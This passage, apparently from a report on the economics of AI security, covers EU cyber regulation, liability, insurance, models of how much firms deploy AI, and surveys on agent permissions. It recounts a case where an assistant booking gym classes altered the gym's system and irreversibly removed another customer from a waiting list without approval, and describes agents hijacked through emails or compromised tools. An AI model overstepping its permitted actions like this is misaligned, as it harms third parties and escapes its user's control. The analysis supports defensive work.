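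Their examples mainly involve systems that choose harmful means on their own, but the method would also suit the false payment, where an attacker hijacked the agent. A court could ask why the developer let an agent that reads strangers' emails move money without confirmation. Liability would then depend on authority exposure, which the developer controls, so it wouldn't matter that nobody could have predicted the attacker's exact wording. The EU had considered a separate law to make fault claims about AI easier to prove, but the European Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

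### How regulation can fail

Regulators can issue rules before companies have what they need to follow them. The European Commission published its guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July 2026, less than seven weeks before reporting began. The guidance runs to more than 80 pages, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The official reporting platform was still not live on 29 June, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *ENISA's Single Reporting Platform Was Still Not Live* (2026), but ENISA had launched it by 14 September.

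The technical standards for the full duties are also late. Makers of some important products may assess their own compliance if they follow an official standard or certification scheme; otherwise, they need an outside assessor. Mondaq's *Countdown To Compliance* reports that the standards they need are not yet available. The delay could create a queue for assessors just before the deadline.

Companies can also comply on paper without becoming safer. In Help Net Security's *The Cyber Resilience Act clock doesn't stop for weekends* (2026), Aurimas Bakas, chief executive of the vendor Copla, recalls a customer who was certified under ISO 27001, a widely used security standard, in three weeks. The customer had changed nothing and felt no safer. This is one anecdote from someone with a commercial interest, but the weakness is real. Checking a document is easier than checking whether an attacker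 could get in, so a busy inspector may settle for the document.

The act lets manufacturers of most ordinary products assess themselves. When it requires an outside assessor, the manufacturer normally chooses and pays the assessor, the same arrangement Anderson criticised in the Common Criteria. Authorities can supervise assessors and withdraw their approval, but they have to detect lenient assessments first. A regulator could reduce the problem by assigning assessors at random or by testing a sample of approved products itself.

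Reporting can also take time away from repairs. Jones, who works for the security vendor Tanium, says the engineers who write a 24-hour warning are often the same people trying to find and fix the flaw. A large company can hire more staff, but a small one may have only a few people who understand the product. If compliance cost €50,000 a year, that would be 0.05% of revenue for a company with €100 million in sales and 10% for one with €500,000.

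The EU has tried to limit this burden. Small companies cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline and can get help with training and testing. Volunteers who publish free software without a commercial purpose are outside the act. Foundations and similar bodies that support open-source software used in commercial products have lighter duties and do not face fines. But a small project still has to work out which rules apply to it. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the act, up from the year before.

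The provisions for open-source software also show why lobbying is hard to judge. Open-source groups campaigned against early drafts that could have made unpaid developers responsible for products other people sold, and the final text better fits how such software is made. Yet large companies can use the same process to delay or weaken rules. They have more lawyers and more money at stake than their customers, who may each lose only a little.

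Even a well-written liability law has little effect if victims cannot trace the harm. A victim of identity theft may have given the same details to a hundred companies. If a company is liable for all the damage it causes, but victims can prove the cause only a quarter of the time, it expects to pay for a quarter of the damage, like the firm in the Gordon–Loeb example that spent £30,000 on security instead of £70,000. Courts could correct this by awarding four times the damage whenever a victim succeeds, but some companies would go bankrupt before paying. Presuming a defect, as the Product Liability Directive allows, makes proof easier but increases the chance that a careful company pays for someone else's mistake.

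This problem is worse when a manipulated assistant gives bad advice than with scam payments. Each payment leaves a record of the sending and receiving accounts, but the user may never suspect that anything was wrong with the advice. The success of the British rule is therefore weak evidence that liability could control manipulation.

### What insurance can add

Insurance can turn an uncertain future loss into a bill a company must pay now. In the Gordon–Loeb example, raising security spending from £30,000 to £70,000 lowers the risk of a £1 million breach from 16% to 8%. If an insurer covers the whole loss and charges only the expected loss, the premium falls from £160,000 to £80,000. The company would spend £40,000 more on security to save £80,000 in premiums, even if its managers had never thought carefully about the risk.

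Insurers can also learn from thousands of claims which precautions work, and require them as a condition of cover. A small company that can't judge security products could benefit from its insurer's experience. The insurer has more reason to judge carefully than an assessor paid by the manufacturer, because it loses money if it approves a careless company.

But the incentive disappears if the insurer cannot observe a company's security. If careful and careless companies pay the same premium, the £40,000 saves the insured company nothing, and it may even spend less on security than before. Questionnaires are cheap, but companies can comply on paper only, as they can with regulation, while a thorough inspection may cost the insurer more than it earns from a small policy. Vaaler suggests that some companies respond to breach-notification laws by buying insurance instead of improving security.

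Insurers also have trouble with losses that happen together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a serious breach every year. If the breaches are independent, the insurer expects about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than 20. If all the companies use one product and a single flaw causes all the breaches, the average is still ten, but the insurer faces no claims in most years and 1,000 in a bad one. It must then hold far more money in reserve, raise its prices or exclude the events that customers fear most.

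Insurance also depends on who is liable. A company has no reason to insure against losses that it can leave to its customers, and its premium will not reflect them. The British refund rule instead made banks pay for scams, which strengthened the commercial case for anti-fraud technology, according to Frontier Economics. A law that made AI companies pay when attackers hijack their agents could create a similar demand for safer designs and for insurers able to assess them.

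## Using AI less or accepting more exposure: models and surveys

When an attacker hijacks an AI agent, the law often leaves the user with the loss. Users can protect themselves by relying on AI less, but then they give up the time and money it would save. If they rely on it more, a successful attacker has more to gain. The best balance depends on how likely an attack is, how much damage it would do, and whether the user can tell a secure system from an insecure one.

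### When users cannot tell which system is safe

Suppose a user gains 1 from a good answer by an AI system and loses 50 from an answer that an attacker has compromised. If the chance of a compromised answer is *p*, the user gains (1 − *p*) − 50*p* on average. This is positive only if *p* is below 1/51, or about 2%. A user can therefore be right to refuse a system that gives a good answer 97 times in 100.

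Now suppose that half the systems on the market have a risk of 0.5% and half have a risk of 7.5%.

| System | Risk | Average gain per task |
|---|---|---|
| One of the better systems | 0.5% | 0.75 |
| One of the worse systems | 7.5% | −2.83 |
| Unknown to the user | 4% | −1.04 |

Users who cannot tell the better systems from the worse ones are better off using none, even though the better ones are worth using. Relying on an unknown system would make sense only if at least 79% of systems were the better kind. The makers of the better systems lose customers because of the worse ones, as in the market for lemons.

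Users can learn from experience if they notice every compromised answer. If they tried a system on harmless tasks first, 19 good answers in a row would raise the chance that it is one of the better systems from 50% to 80%, just enough to start relying on it. But a clean record is weaker evidence about attacks than about accidents, because an attacker can ignore the harmless tasks and wait for one worth attacking, and some backdoors would pass any practical test.

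Real users don't know *p* either, because it depends on how often attackers try as well as how often they succeed. If attacks succeed 5% of the time but attackers reach only one task in 100, *p* is 0.05%, and relying on the system is clearly worthwhile. If attackers start reaching every task, *p* rises to 5% and relying on the system is no longer worthwhile, even though the system has not changed.

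### Choi's model of how much AI to use

A firm has more options than using AI or refusing it. It can choose how widely to use AI and how much to spend on defending it. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, extends the Gordon–Loeb approach to cover both decisions. The model uses five quantities:

- α is deployment, meaning how widely the firm uses AI.
- *d* is its spending on security.
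- θ is the capability of the AI.
- μ is the firm's readiness to benefit from AI, for example through trained staff and standard procedures.
- λ is the severity of losses, which depends on how well the firm can contain a breach.

The firm's profit from AI is

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + *d*)] × λθα − *d*.

The first term is the benefit of using AI. The second is the cost of reorganising work around it, which grows faster as AI spreads through the firm. The third is the expected loss, which is the chance of a breach, α/(α + *d*), times the damage, λθα. Wider use raises both. The damage depends on capability because Choi assumes that firms give more capable systems wider access, and so more authority exposure.

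For any level of deployment, the firm first finds the security spending that minimises its total cost, which is expected losses plus that spending. If λθ is greater than 1, it should spend α(√(λθ) − 1), which lowers the chance of a breach to 1/√(λθ) and brings the total cost to α(2√(λθ) − 1). If λθ is 1 or less, the possible damage is too small to justify extra security.

Subtracting this security cost from the benefits leaves a profit of (θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ))α − α²/2. It is highest when

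α* = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ).

The table shows the best level of deployment for a firm with a readiness of 4. The last column assumes that losses are severe but that the firm gives every new system only the authority it gave the system with capability 1.

| Capability (θ) | No security risk | Mild losses (λ = 1) | Severe losses (λ = 4) | Severe losses, fixed authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
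| 4 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 9 | 13 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 16 | 20 | 13 | 5 | 17 |

The numbers measure how intensively the firm uses AI and have no natural unit, so only the comparisons between them matter.

### Why better AI can mean less use

With severe losses, the firm halves its use of AI when capability rises from 1 to 4. The better system adds 3 to the benefit of each unit of deployment, but the security cost of each unit rises by 4, from 3 to 7. When capability then rises from 4 to 9, the benefit grows by 5 and the security cost by 4, so the firm increases its use again. The benefit is proportional to capability, while the security cost grows only with the square root of capability, so the benefit eventually rises faster than the cost. Deployment is lowest when capability (θ) equals λ. If λ is 1 or less, better AI never reduces deployment.

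In the range where AI use falls, the firm cuts back because a breach would do more damage and the extra defence is expensive, not because breaches become more likely. At a capability of 1 it accepts a one in two chance of a breach, and at 4 it spends enough on defence to reduce the chance to one in four.

The same firm may sensibly refuse an upgrade. Its profit at the best level of deployment is α*²/2, which is 2 at a capability of 1, falls to 0.5 at a capability of 4, and returns to 2 at a capability of 9. A firm that has the weakest system, with a capability of 1, should therefore keep it unless the new one has a capability above 9. Choi calls this the "sandboxing trap". Competition could push firms out of the trap, since a firm may feel forced to upgrade if its rivals do, but the model contains only one firm.

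These results depend on authority rising with capability. In the last column of the table, authority does not rise, and the firm uses more AI after every improvement. So in the model, a firm with severe losses has reason to withhold wide access from capable AI until it can contain the damage, but no reason to avoid capable AI as such. Choi presents the link between capability and authority as an assumption about firms whose controls have fallen behind, and notes that no dataset records how much authority firms give to systems of different capability.

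The model also leaves out some things that could change the result. Attackers in the model don't respond to the firm's choices, although a widely used and powerful system would probably attract more of them, which would strengthen the case for holding back. On the other hand, AI does not help with defence in the model, whereas real firms can use it to find weaknesses and spot intruders. Deployment is a single number, so the model can't represent a firm that uses AI heavily for some tasks and not at all for others.

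Choi illustrates the formula by setting the severity of losses in four industries from IBM's 2024 estimates of data breach costs. With the same AI and the same readiness, the best level of deployment is 2.62 for a retailer and 1.00 for a healthcare company. These figures depend on arbitrary choices of scale and are not estimates of how much AI either industry should use.

### When outsiders bear part of the loss

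A firm can use less AI because of security and still use more than is best for society. Suppose it bears only a quarter of the damage from a breach, so that λ is 1 for the firm but 4 for society as a whole. The firm then uses the amount of AI in the table's mild-loss column, while the severe-loss column shows the amount that is best for society. At a capability of 4, the firm uses five times as much AI as is best for society.

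A regulator might respond by limiting how much AI a firm may use. If the regulator cannot also make the firm defend itself better, each unit of deployment does more harm than it would with proper defence, so the limit has to be stricter. In this example, the best limit is zero at capabilities of 4 and 9, although well-defended use at a level of 1 or 2 would have been worthwhile. Choi therefore prefers rules that reduce the damage from a breach, such as requirements that firms separate data and restrict access, and treats limits on deployment as a fallback.

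### What firms say about holding back

If security risk were the main reason firms avoid AI, surveys of non-users should show it. The most detailed official figures come from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, which surveys firms with ten or more employees. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, published by the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry's advisory AI Council, reports the 2025 results. Among firms that had considered AI but did not use it, 70% said they lacked the expertise, 54% were unsure of the legal consequences and 53% worried about breaching data protection rules or privacy. Only 18% said AI would not be useful.

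These percentages describe only the 11% of EU firms that had considered AI but did not use it. About 20% of firms used AI, and the remaining 69% or so had apparently never considered it. Eurostat did not ask this last group why. Many of them may see no use for AI, so the 18% figure is a poor estimate of how many European firms think it useless.

Markeviciute (2026), in *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*, reports the same survey's results as shares of all firms in each size group. Data protection concerns kept 8.0% of medium-sized firms and 9.3% of large ones from using AI. Since 30% of medium-sized firms and 55% of large ones already used AI, those figures represent about 11% of medium-sized non-users and 21% of large non-users. This fits Choi's model if large firms have more to lose from a breach. However, only firms that had considered using AI could give a reason, and large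 firms are more likely to have considered it.

None of the eight reasons that Eurostat offered was security. Data protection comes closest, but a firm can fear breaking privacy law even if no attacker is involved. The survey therefore cannot show how many firms avoid AI because they fear an attack.

Surveys that do ask about security give very different answers. In the German survey of individuals, only 5% avoided generative AI because of security concerns. SecurityBrief UK reports that 42% of 700 owners and managers of small British firms called cybersecurity fears their biggest obstacle to adopting more digital processes. That question wasn't specifically about AI, and the consultancy behind the survey sells help with certification, including security certification.

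The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* found that firms with no plans to adopt AI most often say it is "not applicable" to their business, and next most often that they don't know what it can do. The San Francisco Fed's *AI Adoption Among Small Businesses* found that small firms that deliberately decided against AI also mention accuracy, intellectual property and the importance of human contact in their work. Most American firms without AI therefore do not seem to be making the trade-off in Choi's model, because they have not found a use for AI or have nobody who could introduce it.

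### How deeply firms use AI

Security could still affect how much firms do with AI once they have it. In Britain, the share of firms with ten or more employees that use AI rose from 12% in late 2023 to 35% in mid-2026, according to the law firm CMS (2026), citing official statistics. Yet the average number of AI technologies per firm using AI rose only from 1.4 to 1.6, and 10% of those firms used AI extensively. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of firms with AI in the American census survey used it in three business functions or fewer.

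The average number of AI technologies used by British firms with AI would have stayed low even if experienced users had expanded quickly, so it does not by itself show caution. The 12% of firms that used AI in 2023 would make up about a third of those using it in 2026. If those early users went from an average of 1.4 technologies to 2.0 and the newcomers started at 1.4, the new average would be 1.6, the observed figure. Statisticians would have to follow the same firms over time to separate caution from inexperience.

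Finance fits less well with the idea that high-risk industries hold back from using AI. A breach at a bank is expensive, yet large financial firms are among the heaviest users of AI in America, and 50% to 60% of the very largest use it. This doesn't refute Choi's model, because it predicts how a firm's use changes as AI improves, and banks may have better controls than most firms. A proper test would compare how firms with strong and weak controls respond to the same new AI model. The census survey doesn't measure controls, and only about 10% of the businesses it contacted responded during the period with the detailed AI questions, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

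### How much access agents get

Choi supports the assumption about weak controls with a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. In *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, Baron (2026) reports that 53% of respondents somewhat agreed and 21% strongly agreed that agents often receive more access than they need. Choi describes the survey as showing that 74% of organisations give AI agents more privileges than necessary, but respondents gave their opinion of how common the problem is, and nobody inspected the agents' permissions.

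The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals. Aembit, a company that sells access controls for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The title also overstates the result, because the 68% who did not say they could distinguish agents' actions from people's "very clearly" include some who could do so less clearly.

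The answers about specific practices are more useful. In 43% of organisations, agents use shared accounts, and in 31% they act under an employee's identity. An agent that logs in as the head of finance can reach everything that person can, even if its only job is to sort invoices, and the logs may not show which of the two made a payment. A third of respondents didn't know how often their organisation changed its agents' login keys, and only 22% said it applied its access rules to agents very consistently. Yet 57% were at least moderately confident that their agents had clear identities and suitable access.

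A study reported by Alger (2026) in *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access* found a wider gap between confidence and practice. Only 33% of AI agents had no more access than they needed, but 94% of respondents were confident that their own agents had no excess access. Together with the 74%, this suggests that many professionals see excessive access as a problem in other organisations. But the two surveys had different respondents, and a security vendor was involved in both.

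Surveys of harm are even less consistent. In April 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reported that 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Five days later, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced another survey in which the figure was 65%. Such a large difference over five days must come from the samples or the questions. The second survey also found that 82% of enterprises had AI agents they had not known about, so they could not have restricted those agents' access.

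### Official advice, bans and exclusions

The strictest official advice comes from the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with the other countries' agencies, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It says organisations should start with little autonomy and expand it as they learn how the agent behaves, and that people, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. It also suggests that organisations consider dropping a low-value process instead of automating it.

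The same document says that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, which are not low-risk settings. It also explains how to control high-stakes actions, for example by requiring several agents and a person to approve them. An organisation that followed the main advice would never let an agent take such actions. The agencies presumably expect some organisations to do so anyway, and want them to do it as safely as possible.

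Some insurers have also become cautious. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurance policies, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability cover. An insurer may use such a clause because it has measured a high risk, because it cannot estimate the risk, or because it fears too many claims at once. Whatever the reason, a firm that loses its cover bears more of its own losses and has more reason to limit what its AI can reach.

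Some employers have banned AI tools. Samsung banned them on company devices in 2023, after engineers put confidential source code into ChatGPT. But a formal ban does not stop all use. In the American census survey, workers used AI for work tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms used it in a business function, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* notes that workers sometimes use AI when their firm has not formally adopted it. If employees move to private accounts, the employer can no longer limit what the tool can access or check afterwards what it did. A ban can therefore increase exposure if enough people ignore it.

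### Personal agents and the gym booking

Many individuals also use AI without being willing to trust it. In a 2025 study of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, 66% of people said they used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. Since then, millions have signed up for personal agents such as Meta's Muse.

These figures do not prove that people are inconsistent, because someone may distrust AI in general and still use it to plan dinner, where a bad recipe does little harm. Signing up also doesn't show whether a person has let the agent spend money or only read a calendar.

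An Australian case from August 2026 shows why the risk is hard to judge from the task. A user asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), citing ABC News, the assistant altered the booking system so it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The user had not explicitly approved either action.

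Booking a gym class seems to be the kind of low-risk task for which official advice permits agents. The harm occurred because the agent could also change other people's bookings, and it affected someone who had never chosen to use an agent. The gym could have prevented it by making its system check that customers changed only their own bookings. The user could have asked to approve each booking, but might not have noticed that one of them required removing a stranger from a list.

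### Too cautious in one place and careless in another

A firm can use too little AI for one task and too much for another. Suppose that using AI to reword public leaflets gains the firm 1 per task, or loses it 5 if an attacker compromises the result. Letting an agent pay invoices gains it 3 per task, or loses it 200 if compromised. If the risk of compromise is 4% for both, the firm gains an average of 0.76 per leaflet task and loses an average of 5.12 per invoice task.

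| Policy | Average result for one task of each kind |
|---|---|
| Use AI for neither | 0 |
| Use AI for both | −4.36 |
| Use AI only for leaflets | 0.76 |
| Use AI only for invoices | −5.12 |

The last policy is the worst, but a firm could easily end up with it. The communications department may ban AI because a mistake in a leaflet would be public, while the finance department connects an agent to the bank because that saves the most time. Each considers the benefit or embarrassment it can see, and neither compares the two risks.

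Habit could have the same effect. Catalini and colleagues point out that the first widely used AI products, such as chatbots and image generators, produced output that people can check within seconds. A user who has corrected a chatbot's wording hundreds of times may feel able to supervise an agent too, although the agent's mistakes can take much longer to appear.

There is no proof yet that the same people are over-cautious in some uses of AI and careless in others. The surveys of non-users and the surveys of agent permissions cover different organisations, and none compares several uses within one firm. They suggest that the two mistakes have different causes. Firms without AI mostly say they lack the skills or have no use for it, while firms with agents often give the agents whatever access an existing account has. Better training could therefore help the first group adopt AI without making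 the second group safer.

### What limited permissions would change

Restricting what an AI system can do reduces the need to know how secure it is. In the earlier example, users who could not tell the systems apart had to refuse them all. Suppose they restrict the system so that the loss from a compromised answer falls from 50 to 10. Users must then carry out the last step themselves, which reduces the value of the task to 0.7. With the same average risk of 4%, they gain 0.27 per task instead of losing 1.04. Being able to identify the better systems would still help, but users no longer have to refuse them all until they can.

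Human approval is the usual alternative to restricting the system. Suppose a user keeps the unrestricted system and spends effort worth 0.3 on checking each answer. This is worthwhile only if the checks catch at least two thirds of the compromised answers. A person who approves a few payments a week may manage that, but someone who clicks "approve" 200 times a day may not. A restriction that the system enforces works equally well however busy the user is.

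Restricting an AI agent's access takes work. In the survey that Baron reports, 20% of respondents said that setting up and maintaining login arrangements for a typical agent takes four to ten days of engineering, and 7% said it takes longer. If engineering costs £500 a day, ten days cost £5,000. Suppose a hijacked agent could do £500,000 of damage with an employee's full access but only £50,000 with its own restricted access, and the yearly chance of a hijacking is 2%. The restriction then saves £9,000 a year and pays for itself in about seven months. A firm that bears only a quarter of the damage saves £2,250 a year and needs more than two years to recover the cost, so it may well decide to use a shared account, which is much quicker to set up.

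Permissions also tend to grow after setup. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical agent that manages purchasing. To avoid delays, the organisation gives it access to the finance system, email and contracts, and reviews that access only when the agent starts work. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can then change contracts and approve payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent appears to have done everything. To prevent this, the organisation would have to check the agent's authority at each sensitive action and include every connected tool in the review.

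Such a review is often impossible for tools that belong to someone else. The security company Ox Security examined MCP servers, which connect agents to outside services, and found that 67% ran on computers controlled by their publishers, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Customers could not check what code these servers were running or whether it had changed. An organisation can refuse to connect them to sensitive systems, but then it loses any benefit of using them there.

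Restricting an assistant's permissions gives little protection when the assistant only gives advice. A chatbot with no access to a bank account can still persuade its user to transfer money into a bad pension. The user can limit the damage only by relying on the chatbot less for large decisions that are hard to reverse, for example by getting a second opinion from someone who doesn't use the same assistant. That takes time, and saving time is one of the main reasons people ask an assistant.
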